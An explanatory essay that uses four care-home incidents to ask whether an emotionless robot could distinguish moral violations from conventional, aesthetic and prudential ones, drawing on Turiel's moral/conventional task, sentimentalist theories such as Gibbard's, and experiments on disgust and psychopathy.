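# How a Robot Without Emotions Could Tell Moral Violations from Breaches of Etiquette or Taste

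## Moral, conventional and aesthetic violations, and the test that separates them

People object to theft, bad manners and bad taste, and most adults can easily tell these objections apart. A thief has wronged somebody, a rude guest has broken a local rule, and the owner of an ugly sofa has done neither. Since the 1970s psychologists have studied how people separate morality from convention, and philosophers have argued over what the results mean. On one influential view, people make this distinction largely through emotions such as guilt and anger. If that is right, a social robot has a problem, because it operates among people who make all of these objections and, as far as anyone can tell, it feels nothing.

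Four cases will keep the problem concrete. A care robot in a residential home for elderly people observes the following in the course of one week:

- A visitor takes cash from a resident's purse.
- A visitor calls an elderly resident by her first name, although the custom of the house is to use surnames.
- A visitor hangs an ugly poster in the lounge.
- A dinner guest spits in his own water glass and then drinks from it.

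A member of staff might object to any of these, but she would probably report the missing cash, speak to someone privately about the name, and take the poster down when nobody was looking. She might say nothing about the glass and move to another table. To respond in roughly the same proportion, the robot first has to know what kind of violation it has observed.

### Four kinds of standard

Definitions of morality differ, but most include a concern with other people's welfare, rights, justice and fairness, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. A moral violation is an act that people judge wrong by such a standard, typically because it harms someone, treats them unfairly or violates their rights. The visitor who takes the cash from the purse leaves the resident poorer and takes what belongs to her, and this would be true even if no rule forbade it.

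A conventional violation breaks a rule that holds only because a group or an authority has adopted it. The main examples here come from etiquette; *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how preschoolers judge humans and robots, adds dress codes and queuing. Such rules are useful because they let people know what to expect from one another. In a home where everyone uses surnames, residents don't have to guess how familiar a stranger means to be. But another home could use first names and lose nothing, and the director of this one could change the custom tomorrow.

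Breaches of convention can also hurt people, so harm alone does not distinguish them from moral violations. The resident may well feel belittled when a stranger calls her Margaret. Landy (2016), in *Representations of moral violations*, explains that psychologists who defend the distinction look at where the harm comes from. An unprovoked punch in the face hurts whatever the local customs are, but eating a steak with one's hands in an upscale American restaurant upsets other diners only because of what Americans expect in restaurants. By the same reasoning, the resident's hurt depends on a custom about names, while losing the money from her purse would harm her whatever the custom.

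An aesthetic violation is a failure to meet a standard of taste or good design. The visitor's ugly poster makes the lounge worse, but the visitor has not robbed anyone or, assuming the home has no rule about posters, broken a rule. Prudential standards concern a person's own interests. A resident who crosses a wet floor without her walking frame is unwisely endangering herself. Children treat prudential matters as separate from an early age. In *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, Gasser, Dammert and Murphy (2022) report that younger children accept adult control over safety and health, though adolescents do not. They also report that even young children regard the choice of friends, toys or clothes as their own business.

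One act can violate several standards at once. If the poster mocked a resident's religion, it would be unkind as well as ugly, and a robot that classified it only as a breach of taste would miss the more serious objection.

### Two meanings of "moral"

The word "moral" has two opposites, "immoral" and "non-moral", which the philosopher William Frankena distinguished in the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* treats his distinction as the starting point for the whole subject. A judgment is moral as opposed to immoral if it is correct, or at least justified. When "moral" is opposed to "non-moral", it describes the kind of judgment, which could instead be prudential, religious, aesthetic, legal and so on.

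If the visitor with the purse is the resident's niece, and her aunt had asked her to take some money for groceries, then she did nothing wrong. But whether she did wrong is still a moral question about property and consent, not a question of manners.

The care robot must first separate moral matters from non-moral ones, and then reach a verdict. It can fail at either step. For example, it might correctly classify the taking of cash as a moral matter and still accuse the niece unjustly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers who have shown that people treat a judgment as moral rather than conventional occasionally confuse the two steps and write as if they had shown the judgment to be true.

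### Turiel's moral/conventional task

The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel devised the standard test of the distinction. His teacher Lawrence Kohlberg, like Jean Piaget before him, believed that young children think of all rules in the same way. On Kohlberg's account, a child under about six thinks an act is wrong mainly because adults are likely to punish it. Turiel suspected instead that small children already treat hitting and untidiness as different sorts of offence, and he needed a test that would show this in children too young to explain what "moral" means.

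Turiel took his questions from moral philosophy. R. M. Hare had argued that moral rules must be universalizable. Turiel took this to mean that they apply to other people, places and times, so if it is morally wrong to push a child off a swing here, it is also wrong in another town and was wrong in the past. Alan Gewirth had argued that moral obligations are categorical, meaning that neither a person's wishes nor an institution's practices can cancel them. If so, pushing the child stays wrong even when the school principal says there is no rule against it. Philosophers never agreed that a judgment needs either feature to count as moral, but Turiel adopted both as working hypotheses and built the moral/conventional task around them.

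Psychologists have since run the task in many versions. *Individual Differences in Prototypical Moral and Conventional Judgments* (Jambon and Smetana, 2017) gives the full procedure for interviews with 101 children aged four to six. The experimenter begins with a vignette, a short illustrated story about a transgression in a classroom. In one moral story, a child hits another child to get a toy. In another, a child who has finished his own snack takes someone else's. In the two conventional stories, a child leaves a backpack on the floor instead of in its cubby, and a child gets up for a second snack without raising a hand and asking. Each story opens with a picture of the act under a red X, so every child knows the class has a rule against it.

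Next the experimenter asks whether the act was "ok or not ok", and how bad it was. Answers to the first question barely distinguish moral from conventional violations. Only four of the children accepted either the hitting or the stealing, and they condemned the backpack and the unraised hand about as often.

Psychologists sort violations by the answers to follow-up questions, which they call criterion judgments. To ask about authority, Jambon and Smetana showed the children a different teacher, shrugging, explained that she does not mind if the children in her class hit or leave their backpacks on the floor, and asked whether it would be OK then. An act is authority independent if it would still be wrong with the authority's permission. To ask about rules, they described a school that has no rule against the act and lets children do it. Turiel's own version also includes questions about other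 places and times, and an act is generalizable if it would be wrong there too.

In the full task, the experimenter also asks for a justification. Children explaining a moral violation tend to point to the victim ("because it hurts"), as Gasser and colleagues report, whereas for a conventional violation they cite the rule or predict chaos. Preschoolers often struggle to put such reasons into words, so researchers who work with them rely on the criterion judgments.

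Adults can answer more abstract versions of the questions. Landy asked Americans to imagine a country whose people had all decided together, some time ago, that the act in question was okay. The participants then said whether the act would still be wrong for someone who had grown up in that country and lived there.

If a participant judges an act wrong even with permission, and wrong in other places and times, the experimenter records that the participant views it as a moral violation. If the participant judges it wrong, but acceptable where an authority permits it and in other places or times, the experimenter records a conventional violation. The participant's justifications provide further evidence. Appeals to harm, injustice and rights suggest a moral violation, while appeals to custom, coordination, authority and the threat of punishment suggest a conventional one. The result describes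 how one person sees an act, so two people can produce different results for the same act.

### What children answer

From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, Turiel and other researchers used this format in many studies, and the results overwhelmingly matched his prediction. Children said that hitting, stealing and destroying someone's property would be wrong with or without a rule, at their own school or any other. They also disapproved of wearing pajamas to school, chewing gum in class and calling the teacher by her first name, but they no longer objected if a suitable authority allowed the act. The first-name example closely resembles the care home's second case. Critics have since disputed how well the pattern holds in other cultures and for adult crimes, but researchers have found it for schoolyard offences in several countries.

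According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most children show the pattern by their fourth birthday, and often earlier. In *Developmental changes and individual differences in young children's moral judgments*, Smetana, Rote and colleagues followed 70 American children, aged two and a half to four, for a year. The children already distinguished moral from conventional violations at the first interview, but only the older ones did so when rating how much punishment each violation deserved. Over the year, the children came to better understand that a moral violation is wrong regardless of authority.

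These are averages, and individual answers vary. When the teacher did not mind, the children in Jambon and Smetana's study still answered "not ok" 55 percent of the time for hitting and stealing, compared with 41 percent for the backpack and the unraised hand. Their ratings of badness differed more, at 1.09 against 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 2. After combining the measures and allowing for measurement error, the researchers estimated the average gap at 0.94 standard deviations, which is large by the usual standards in psychology. But some children drew the distinction much more sharply than others.

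*No Fair!* (Yucel, Brence and Vaish, 2026) reports a weaker result on the question that should matter most, whether children think an act stays wrong when an authority allows it. The 62 four-year-olds in the study rated moral violations such as hitting and pushing as worse than conventional ones such as wearing pajamas to school. The researchers then asked 30 of the children whether each act they had called bad would be okay if their teacher said so. The children answered "not okay" about 70 percent of the time for the moral violations and 64 percent for the conventional ones, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The format may explain part of this. Young children find it hard to reason about situations contrary to fact, so Jambon and Smetana used pictures and a fairly long explanation to help them imagine an unusual permission. Yucel and colleagues used a single spoken sentence. It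 seems safe to conclude that four-year-olds respond differently to the two kinds of violation, but it is less clear that all of them firmly grasp authority independence.

### The poster and the water glass

Turiel's questions work well for the purse and the first name. The poster is harder to classify because Turiel designed the task to separate morality from convention and didn't need it to identify matters of taste. Many people would presumably say that hanging an ugly poster is not wrong at all, in which case the follow-up questions don't apply.

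Someone who did call the poster wrong, meaning that it looks awful, could give misleading answers. The director's permission would not make it less ugly, and it would be just as ugly in another home's lounge or a year ago. Those answers have the same form as the answers about the stolen cash, so the scoring rule would classify bad taste as a moral violation. Only the justification would reveal the mistake, since "it's hideous" mentions neither a victim nor a rule. A robot that checked only authority independence and generalizability could make this error, so it needs a separate way to recognize complaints about taste.

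The water glass raises a different difficulty. Nichols (2002), in *Norms with feeling*, asked people about breaches of etiquette that are also disgusting, such as spitting at the table. Emotion Researcher's *Disgust, Racism and the Moral-Conventional Distinction* describes the version used here, in which a diner spits in his drink before taking a sip. Nichols found that people distinguish such acts from ordinary conventional violations along the same dimensions that distinguish moral violations, even though the diner harms nobody and spitting in his own glass seems to be a matter of manners.

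The breach of etiquette only partly matched a moral violation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, American college students in Nichols's research judged the breach wrong regardless of authority but did not generalize that judgment to other places and times. The scoring rule has no category for this combination. Nichols concluded more broadly that an emotional mechanism helps people draw the moral/conventional distinction.

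### Emotional guidance

A member of staff who witnesses the four incidents reacts emotionally, without working through Turiel's questions. The theft makes her angry, perhaps before she could explain why. She winces at the first name, sighs at the poster and is disgusted by the glass. Emotional guidance is the role such feelings play as evidence that something is wrong and of what kind of wrong it is.

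Decety (2011) defends the first half of this idea. His study measured brain activity in people of different ages in response to intentional harm. He reads the results as support for the view that negative emotion alerts a person to the moral importance of a situation by causing discomfort, so that the emotion can precede the moral judgment and help cause it. He acknowledges that researchers still disagree about whether emotion produces moral judgments or follows from them. The second half of the idea, that different feelings point to different kinds of wrong, is a stronger claim. The water glass example suggests that feelings are a fallible guide here, since strong disgust may lead people to treat a harmless lapse of manners as something more serious.

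The robot's cameras can record a hand, a purse and some banknotes, but the robot feels no discomfort to mark the event as important. It needs some other signal that an event matters, and some other basis for deciding what kind of event it is.

Turiel's task offers some reason to think that a substitute for emotion is possible, because the experimenter never asks what the participant feels. The questions concern permission, place, time and reasons. Turiel thought that children reach their moral judgments largely by reasoning about experience. A child sees what a blow does to the victim and recognizes from this that hitting is wrong. A machine with enough information about acts and their consequences might answer every question in the task as a person would. That would leave open whether its answers were moral judgments or only good imitations of the judgments of beings who can feel guilt and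 anger.

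## The argument that moral concepts require emotions

Some philosophers think a machine could only imitate moral judgment, because emotions are part of what it means to call something wrong. Theories that root moral judgment in emotion are called sentimentalist, and they differ greatly in what a robot would need to make moral judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* distinguishes two kinds. Explanatory sentimentalists hold that emotions ultimately explain why people have the moral thoughts they have. Judgment sentimentalists hold that those thoughts consist of emotions or similar states, so that thinking a neighbor did wrong is more like wanting to hit an uncooperative computer than like believing that Pluto is a planet.

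Judgment sentimentalists hold that moral judgments consist of emotions. If they are right, the care robot makes no moral judgments. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, sets out one argument for their view, which is that emotions are both necessary and sufficient for moral judgment. Eggers concludes that the available evidence is equally compatible with the rival view that moral judgments are beliefs.

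Neo-sentimentalism is harder to dismiss. On this view, to judge an act wrong is to judge that certain emotions, such as guilt and resentment, are fitting responses to it. The person judging need not feel either emotion at the time. A staff member who calmly reads about the theft in a logbook a month later can still judge that the thief ought to feel guilty.

### Gibbard's formula

Allan Gibbard gave the best-known version in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, an act is morally wrong if and only if it is rational for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent him for it. "Rational" here means that the emotion fits what happened, not that feeling it is beneficial. If the director of the home offered a bonus to staff who felt guilty about using first names, they would profit from feeling guilty, but using first names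 would be no more immoral. Philosophers call such a bonus the wrong kind of reason for an emotion, and they have had trouble saying what the right kind is. In *Values and Emotions*, Christine Tappolet argues that an emotion is appropriate when it corresponds to the evaluative facts.

Nye (2022), in *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices*, defines wrongness by emotions rather than by Turiel's list of harm, justice and rights, because people have coherently, if often mistakenly, condemned a much wider range of things. They have thought it wrong to take drugs, clone animals, utter curse words or neglect a religious practice, and have even moralized etiquette, without believing that anyone was worse off. The only thing Nye can find that all these judgments share is that the people making them think guilt and anger fitting. Suppose a resident insists that a visitor sins by calling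 an elder by her first name. The resident isn't misusing the word. She thinks the visitor ought to feel guilty, and the other residents can understand her and disagree.

One objection is that if guilt is simply the feeling of having done wrong, defining wrongness in terms of guilt is circular and explains nothing. Nye replies with the example of someone who breaks a friend's lamp despite taking every care, and feels guilty while firmly believing that he did nothing wrong. He doesn't seem to be contradicting himself, so his guilt can't contain the belief that he did wrong, and it should be possible to say what guilt is without mentioning that belief. Tappolet accepts that the definition is circular but argues that the circularity is not vicious.

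Gibbard saw that his formula fits blame better than wrongness. In his example, a grieving person lashes out at a friend who has come to offer condolences. The outburst may well be wrong, but the grief excuses it, and the friend has no good reason to be angry. Nye therefore ties wrongness to a different emotion, the feeling of obligation people have before they act, such as when they see someone in trouble and feel that they "just can't" leave. The difference would matter in a care home. If a resident with dementia walks off with somebody else's purse, nobody should resent her, but a robot that looked only for fitting resentment could miss that the purse still has to be returned.

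### Sorting the care-home cases by emotion

Sorting violations this way requires knowing which emotion goes with which kind of violation. *A guide to moral knowledge* (Vaccarezza, 2017) summarizes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's classification of emotions. In his classification, people feel guilt when they themselves break a moral rule and embarrassment when they themselves break a social convention. They feel anger at insults and unfair treatment, and disgust at people who break local rules about how to use their bodies. *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge* (Hutton, 2025) suggests amusement as an aesthetic emotion and fear as a prudential one.

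The visitor who took the cash should feel guilty, and the resident and staff have good reason to resent him, so the theft is a moral violation. The visitor who said "Margaret" should at most feel embarrassed once somebody explains the custom. But if he used her first name to belittle her, resentment would fit, and the same words would become a moral matter.

Considering which emotion fits correctly classifies the poster, which Turiel's follow-up questions misclassified. Few people would think the visitor should feel guilty about hanging it, and a wince or a laugh fits well enough. Likewise, fear is the fitting response to a resident crossing a wet floor without her walking frame.

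At the dinner table, it matters which emotion fits, not merely which one occurs. Haidt lists disgust among the moral emotions, but Gibbard's formula includes only guilt and resentment. The diner has reason to feel embarrassed but little reason to feel guilty, so his lapse would be a breach of etiquette, as most people would say on reflection.

The case of the niece who took her aunt's money for groceries shows how Gibbard's formula handles both of the robot's tasks. Her case is moral because the dispute is about whether anger at her is fitting. Once the aunt confirms that she asked for the groceries, anger is plainly not fitting, and the niece is cleared. The formula therefore gives the robot a usable question to ask about each incident, but a robot that has never felt guilt or resentment might not be able to answer it.

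### Rodogno's argument

The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno argued in 2016 that today's robots cannot. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, reports his reasoning in order to rebut it. Laid out in steps, with the unstated ones filled in, it runs:

1. A moral agent must have the concept *morally wrong*.
2. To have a concept is to be able to use it correctly.
3. Using *morally wrong* correctly requires mastery of when emotions such as guilt and anger are warranted.
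4. Only a being that can feel these emotions can fully master when they are warranted.
5. Today's robots cannot feel them.
6. Therefore today's robots lack the concept and are not moral agents.

Gibbard's formula supports the third step but not the fourth, which a neo-sentimentalist could consistently reject. A person who has never lost anyone, for example, can usually tell when grief is appropriate.

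Rodogno supports the fourth step with an analogy. He holds that having the concept *red* partly consists in having justified visual experiences of red things. He imagines a blind person with a device that identifies the light frequencies of everything she touches. She can say that a tomato is red, that a lime is a different color, and that a fire engine matches the tomato. She can draw most of the inferences about color that sighted people draw. But people also connect colors with happiness, tiredness and calm, and Rodogno thinks she cannot grasp these connections because they depend on how the colors look. Similarly, a care robot might flag every theft but fail to grasp why the resident still wants an apology after getting her money back.

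Rodogno leaves open that robots might one day be moral agents. He thinks such robots would be so similar to people that deciding to build one would be almost as serious, ethically, as deciding to have a child.

### Semler's three replies

Semler's target is broader than Rodogno's argument. She denies that a moral agent needs phenomenal consciousness, meaning experience that feels like something from the inside. She defines a moral agent as one that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. By her standard for having concepts, a thinker who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. A thinker with moral concepts should at least be able to tell moral norms from conventional ones, so a robot would have to pass Turiel's task to meet her standard.

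Semler's first reply to Rodogno is that he requires too much for someone to have a concept. It seems wrong to say that the blind person lacks the concept *red* altogether merely because she cannot make some inferences. Semler compares her to Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, who knows every physical fact about color but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether Mary learns something when she first sees red. According to Semler, they take for granted that she already had the concept.

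This works well against Rodogno's example, since the link between blue and calm is at the edge of what anyone means by "blue", but less well against Gibbard, whose formula defines wrongness by its link to guilt. Someone who missed that link would miss the center of the concept. Semler would presumably answer as she does about pain. Nobody can feel another person's pain, so people think about it using a third-person concept: those in pain want it to stop, it changes how they act, and causing it is bad. A robot could have that concept and a third-person concept of guilt too, and Gibbard's formula does not obviously require any other kind.

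Semler also replies that the blind person can learn the inferences she is missing. Other people can tell her that blue is calming, and she can study the neural mechanisms that make it so. She might even work out that red evokes anger from knowing that it is the color of fire and blood. In the same way, a robot could learn what people resent and work out what they would resent in new cases.

Rodogno, however, requires mastery of when emotions are *warranted*, and a record of what people resent doesn't show when resentment is warranted. Hutton describes someone raised in a homophobic society who feels indignant when a gay couple show affection in public. A robot that learned from such reactions would learn to condemn the couple. But this doesn't support Rodogno's argument, because the indignant person feels the emotion and still judges the case wrongly. Both the robot and the person need another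 way to check the reaction, such as asking whether the couple has harmed anyone. Feeling the emotion doesn't provide that check, so a lack of emotion can't be what stops the robot from making it.

Finally, Semler says that nobody should assume a system without feelings can't use moral concepts correctly. She thinks it may be an open empirical question whether engineers can build one that does. She appeals to the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly as a human does but has no experience, and so by definition would use the word "wrong" as humans do.

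The appeal to zombies shows at most that *felt* emotion is unnecessary for moral concepts. A zombie duplicates every function of a human being, including those of guilt and anger. Something in it keeps it awake after it has betrayed a friend and makes it apologize in the morning, even if that something has no felt quality. The care robot has nothing that performs the function of guilt, felt or unfelt. Semler is right that it is an empirical question whether such a system could use moral concepts correctly. She grants that some existing AI systems use them accurately and appropriately, though she adds that people seem to mean something more when they say that a human has a concept.

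### Applying the concept, understanding it and being moved by it

"Morality requires emotions" can mean at least three things. A robot might need emotions to apply the concept of wrongness, to understand it, or to be moved by it. People often take an argument for one of these claims as an argument for all of them.

A robot applies the concept if it reliably classes the theft as a moral violation and the use of a first name as a breach of etiquette, and does as well with new incidents. The case that emotion is necessary is weakest for this ability. May (2018), in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, argues that ordinary moral judgment depends largely on quick, unconscious reasoning about what happened and who caused it. People condemn a woman who poisons a colleague's coffee much less if she mistook the poison for sugar, although the colleague dies either way. A machine can also take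 such a mistake into account. May's evidence suggests that much of moral judgment is inference, but it comes from human beings, who all have some feelings, so it can't show directly how a mind without any would perform.

Understanding is more demanding, because someone might follow a moral rulebook perfectly without knowing why the rules are there. Semler borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. For Hills, a person understands why an act is wrong if she can follow somebody else's explanation, give one in her own words, and reach the right conclusion from similar reasons in a similar case. A robot that could explain why it was wrong to take the resident's cash, and see that the same reasons apply to her pension card but not to a free newspaper in the lobby, would meet much of this standard, which has no explicit requirement for feeling.

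Carissa Véliz, another philosopher, objects that an agent needs at least some acquaintance with pleasure and pain, even if it hasn't felt every kind. Semler answers that people regularly understand the importance of experiences they can't have. A man can see what is wrong with how an office treats women, and many people understand why it would be wrong to hurt an octopus, though no human knows what one feels. But as Semler admits, everyone in these examples is conscious. They may be extrapolating from their own pain, and no known being has moral understanding without any experience to extrapolate from. Semler's argument leaves the burden of proof with Véliz but doesn't settle the question.

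A robot could classify the theft correctly and explain what was wrong with it without being motivated to do anything about it. Philosophers called internalists would say that such a robot had not made a moral judgment, because they think a sincere moral judgment motivates by itself. Externalists think motivation requires a separate desire. They can point to people who seem to know right from wrong but not to care, though the two sides have argued over whether psychopaths are an example.

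Semler allows that the robot could have desires. On a widely held account, a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, and it need not feel like anything. A robot could then want residents to be well off. It might even have fewer selfish desires than people do, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying them. May concludes more cautiously that feelings may be necessary for normal moral development and motivation in humans, but not for mature moral judgment.

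On Nye's account, feeling obligated to help someone in need is an aversion to leaving them, not to feeling guilty. If you had a pill that would let you walk away without guilt, the feeling of obligation would give you no reason to take it. An engineer who built a robot to keep an internal guilt signal low would therefore give it the wrong motive, because the robot could satisfy that motive by switching off the signal.

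Only the claim about applying the concept matters for the care robot's first task, which is to tell the four incidents apart. Even if Rodogno's conclusion about moral agency is correct, the robot could still distinguish thefts from bad manners without making a mistake.

### Emotions as a source of moral knowledge

The robot still has to find out which acts are wrong, and some philosophers think that everyone does this through emotions. Vaccarezza argues that people can appreciate norms and values as such only through moral emotions. She adopts the view that emotions reveal a world of human values that is fairly objective but can't be accessed any other way. If this is right, a robot without emotions would lack the only means of access to those values.

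Vaccarezza weakens this claim when she proposes telling sound emotions from misleading ones by comparing them with other emotions, reasons, background knowledge and what one sees and hears. A robot can have reasons and background knowledge. Other sentimentalists think of emotions more as instruments. In *Moral sentimentalism*, Gert (2015) describes a family of views on which people use their sentiments as they use their capacity to feel heat, to detect an external property whose nature they can then investigate. A thermometer measures heat without feeling it. No account of wrongness is universally accepted, but on these views a robot could in principle detect wrongness without feeling emotions.

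Emotions are also an unreliable way to detect wrongs, as Hutton acknowledges, though he defends the idea that people can gain ethical knowledge through emotion. In his terms, indignation is fitting only if its target really is wrong, and guilt only if the person really is to blame for a wrong. Confucius reported that at seventy he could follow his heart's desires without overstepping the bounds of propriety, and someone with such a heart could safely believe whatever her emotions suggested. Other people can't, because they grow up with prejudices, and because hangovers, irritating noises and perhaps even bad smells affect how they react. If they trusted every emotion, they would form too many false beliefs for the habit to yield knowledge.

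Hutton's solution is to keep the unreliable emotions but be more selective about which to believe. He illustrates it with two women whose eyesight is 99 percent accurate by day and 50 percent accurate at night. Amina believes everything she sees, so if she has equal numbers of experiences by day and by night, 74.5 percent of her beliefs are true. Saira sees no better than Amina, but she suspends judgment at night, so 99 percent of her beliefs are true.

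Just as darkness warns us not to trust our eyes, several signs warn us not to trust an emotion. One is a negative emotion about the emotion, such as embarrassment at having become indignant. In Hutton's example, 800 of Amina's 1,000 ethical emotions are fitting and 200 are not. She is uneasy about 160 of the unfitting ones and 40 of the fitting ones. If she ignores every emotion that makes her uneasy, she forms 800 beliefs, of which 760 are true, and her reliability rises from 80 to 95 percent. If she also ignores emotions that come with a feeling of doubt, it rises to 98.9 percent. Another warning sign is a bad mood with no intelligible cause, as when a neighbor's lawnmower has been whining all morning.

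These illustrative numbers depend on Amina feeling uneasy at the right moments. Prejudice is the hard case, because someone brought up to find gay couples offensive has probably also learned to feel comfortable taking offence. Suppose that half of Amina's 200 unfitting emotions came from a prejudice that never made her uneasy, and that she caught the other half as often as before. She would form 120 false beliefs alongside her 760 true ones, making her only about 86 percent reliable. Hutton acknowledges that there are no guarantees and that some people's warning signs will mislead them.

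Hutton's method does not depend on emotion, as the night vision example shows. A robot could also withhold judgment when the lounge is dark, when it has seen only the end of an incident, or when it has often been wrong about similar ones. But it lacks the 1,000 emotions to start from. Hutton's account of those emotions is encouraging, though. He says an emotional disposition is reliable when it responds to ordinary, non-ethical facts about an act, such as that the cash left the purse and the owner had not agreed, in a pattern that matches the act's ethical status. A machine can respond to those facts too, if somebody can give it the right pattern.

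### Children who do not yet understand guilt

Shaun Nichols, the sentimentalist whose example of a spitting dinner guest was used for the fourth care-home case, makes the most direct objection to Gibbard. He calls Gibbard's theory "seriously overintellectualized". If judging an act wrong means judging that guilt is appropriate, then only people who can judge when guilt is appropriate can make moral judgments. According to the developmental psychologists Nichols cites, children do not understand complex emotions like guilt until they are about seven. Yet they pass the moral/conventional task by the age of four, and Nichols takes passing it as evidence of a basic capacity for moral judgment. He concludes that four-year-olds make moral judgments, so Gibbard must be wrong about what such judgments are.

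A defender of Gibbard could reply in several ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that any version of the task reliably picks out moral judgments, and the four-year-olds in Yucel and colleagues' study barely distinguished the two kinds of violation when asked about a teacher's permission. Gibbard's formula also mentions other people's resentment, and a small child who shouts "That's not fair!" arguably has some idea of when anger is in order. The defender might also say that the formula describes an adult's concept, of which a four-year-old has only part. But that last reply would weaken Rodogno's argument considerably, because if a child can have part of the concept without understanding guilt, and can use that part to separate hitting from untidiness, then a robot might do so as well.

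In *Sentimentalism naturalized*, Nichols argues that emotional responses do play a key role in everyday moral judgment, but that contemporary sentimentalists make the judgment itself far too complex. A four-year-old may have no view about when guilt is appropriate, but seeing another child get hit upsets her. On Nichols's account, this much simpler reaction makes hitting seem different from wearing pajamas to school, and the robot lacks this reaction too.

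## What experiments show about feeling and the moral/conventional distinction

If Nichols is right that a simple emotional reaction makes hitting seem different from wearing pajamas to school, then people's answers in the moral/conventional task should depend on what they feel. Some psychologists have tested this by asking ordinary people about acts that provoke strong feelings but have no obvious victim. Others have given the task to people who respond unusually to others' feelings, chiefly people with psychopathy and autistic people.

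One clear case of a person who lacks an emotion but still reliably distinguishes moral from conventional violations would show that not every agent needs that emotion to do so. Researchers have found some promising candidates, but none is quite that clear. Such a case would be more useful to someone building a care robot than evidence that people rely on emotion to draw the distinction, because a machine might draw it another way.

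### Disgust at the dinner table

Nichols's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, has two parts. Children learn many rules from parents and others, including rules about hitting and rules about table manners. Separately, people react emotionally to some of the acts these rules forbid, most notably acts that make someone suffer. When a rule has this emotional backing, people treat it as more than a convention. Disgust is also a strong emotion, so Nichols predicted that people would treat rules against disgusting behavior the same way, even when nobody gets hurt.

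Nichols tested this by comparing stories about hitting and pajamas with the one about Bill, the diner who spits in his water glass. To find out whether Bill's offence depended on authority, he asked whether it would be OK if the hosts had said beforehand that anyone could spit in their food or drink. Participants treated the spitting more like the hitting than the pajamas, but they explained their answers by citing disgust, not harm.

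In a second experiment, Nichols looked for evidence that disgust was responsible. Participants judged the stories and then filled in a questionnaire measuring how easily they were disgusted. Those with high scores rated the disgusting acts as significantly more serious than those with low scores did. The low scorers were also more likely to say that the host's permission would make the spitting acceptable, so they treated it more like ordinary bad manners.

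Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron challenged both experiments in 2009. Nichols had chosen the case of Bill because it seemed to have no victim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most telling complaint from Royzman and his colleagues was that Nichols had never asked participants whether Bill's behavior affected anyone. When they repeated the experiment and asked, 71 percent said that it negatively affected the other guests. The participants who saw harm were also more likely to say that Bill shouldn't spit even if the host allowed it.

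Emotion is still part of this explanation. The guests' harm presumably consists of being disgusted, so a participant has to know that spit revolts people at dinner. She needn't feel revolted herself, though, and a robot could know the same fact. Some participants may also have felt revolted first and then looked for a victim to justify the feeling, and a correlation between seeing harm and refusing permission can't rule that out.

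Royzman and his colleagues also suspected that the order of the tasks in Nichols's second experiment had affected its result. Someone who has just condemned a man for spitting in his glass may describe herself as more squeamish than she would on another day. So Royzman's team gave participants the disgust questionnaire two weeks before the stories. They then asked whether the spitting would still be wrong if no social norm forbade it, or in a country where people thought it was fine. They call a judgment "socially transcendent" if it stays the same under such changes. Disgust sensitivity did not predict socially transcendent judgments, but ratings of the act's harm correlated with them.

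The second result counts more heavily against Nichols than the first, because it concerns the judgments his theory was meant to explain. It has limits, however. Squeamish people may still find spitting more *serious*, even if their squeamishness doesn't affect whether they think a host can permit it. People also differ in how well they handle questions about imaginary rules, as Royzman later found with Landy and Goodwin. And both teams compared people who already differed in squeamishness instead of changing how disgusted anyone felt, which is a weak way to establish what disgust causes.

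To explain their findings, Royzman and his colleagues suggested that evolution has equipped people with something like Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being even on a human's orders. On this account, when people learn a rule about harming others, the built-in prohibition makes them treat the rule as binding whatever an authority says. The experiments support the link between harm and authority independence much better than they support the claim that the link is innate. Even if the whole account is correct, it describes human beings. It would be grounds for optimism about the care robot mainly because the human mechanism responds to harm and doesn't obviously require a feeling.

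### Psychopathic offenders

Concern for victims is more relevant than disgust to the theft in the care home. If that concern is what makes a theft seem worse than a breach of etiquette, then people who have little of it should have trouble with Turiel's task. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include reduced empathy and guilt and a lack of attachment to other people. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, a review of research on moral judgment, reports that people with psychopathy have weaker bodily responses to others' distress and are worse at recognizing sad and fearful faces. They don't appear to have trouble working out what other people think when the task has no emotional content.

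In 1995 the psychologist R. James Blair gave a version of the task to ten psychopathic offenders of normal intelligence and ten non-psychopathic ones, all charged with murder or manslaughter. He asked them about the kind of misbehavior that children see in a schoolyard. The non-psychopathic offenders answered much as other adults do, but the psychopathic offenders responded in the same way to moral and conventional violations. Blair reported similar results in 1997 for children with psychopathic tendencies, whom he compared with children who had other emotional and behavioral difficulties.

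Levy (2013) points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that Blair's psychopathic offenders tended to say that no violation would be acceptable, whoever permitted it. They treated conventional rules like moral ones, which is the opposite of treating hitting as just another broken rule. A robot that thought all rules were conventional would be dangerous, because in the care home it would say that a visitor may take the cash if the director agrees. A robot that answered like the offenders would mostly be annoying. It would say that a visitor must never call a resident Margaret, even if the director has abolished surnames.

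Blair thought that the psychopathic offenders were trying to show how seriously they now took every rule, because they hoped for early release. That may be right, but the non-psychopathic offenders were in prison too and presumably also wanted to leave. They evidently knew that they could seem reformed without objecting to chewing gum when the teacher allows it. So even if Blair's explanation is correct, the psychopathic offenders' answers suggest that they didn't know the distinction between moral and conventional rules, or didn't think to use it as an ordinary liar would have.

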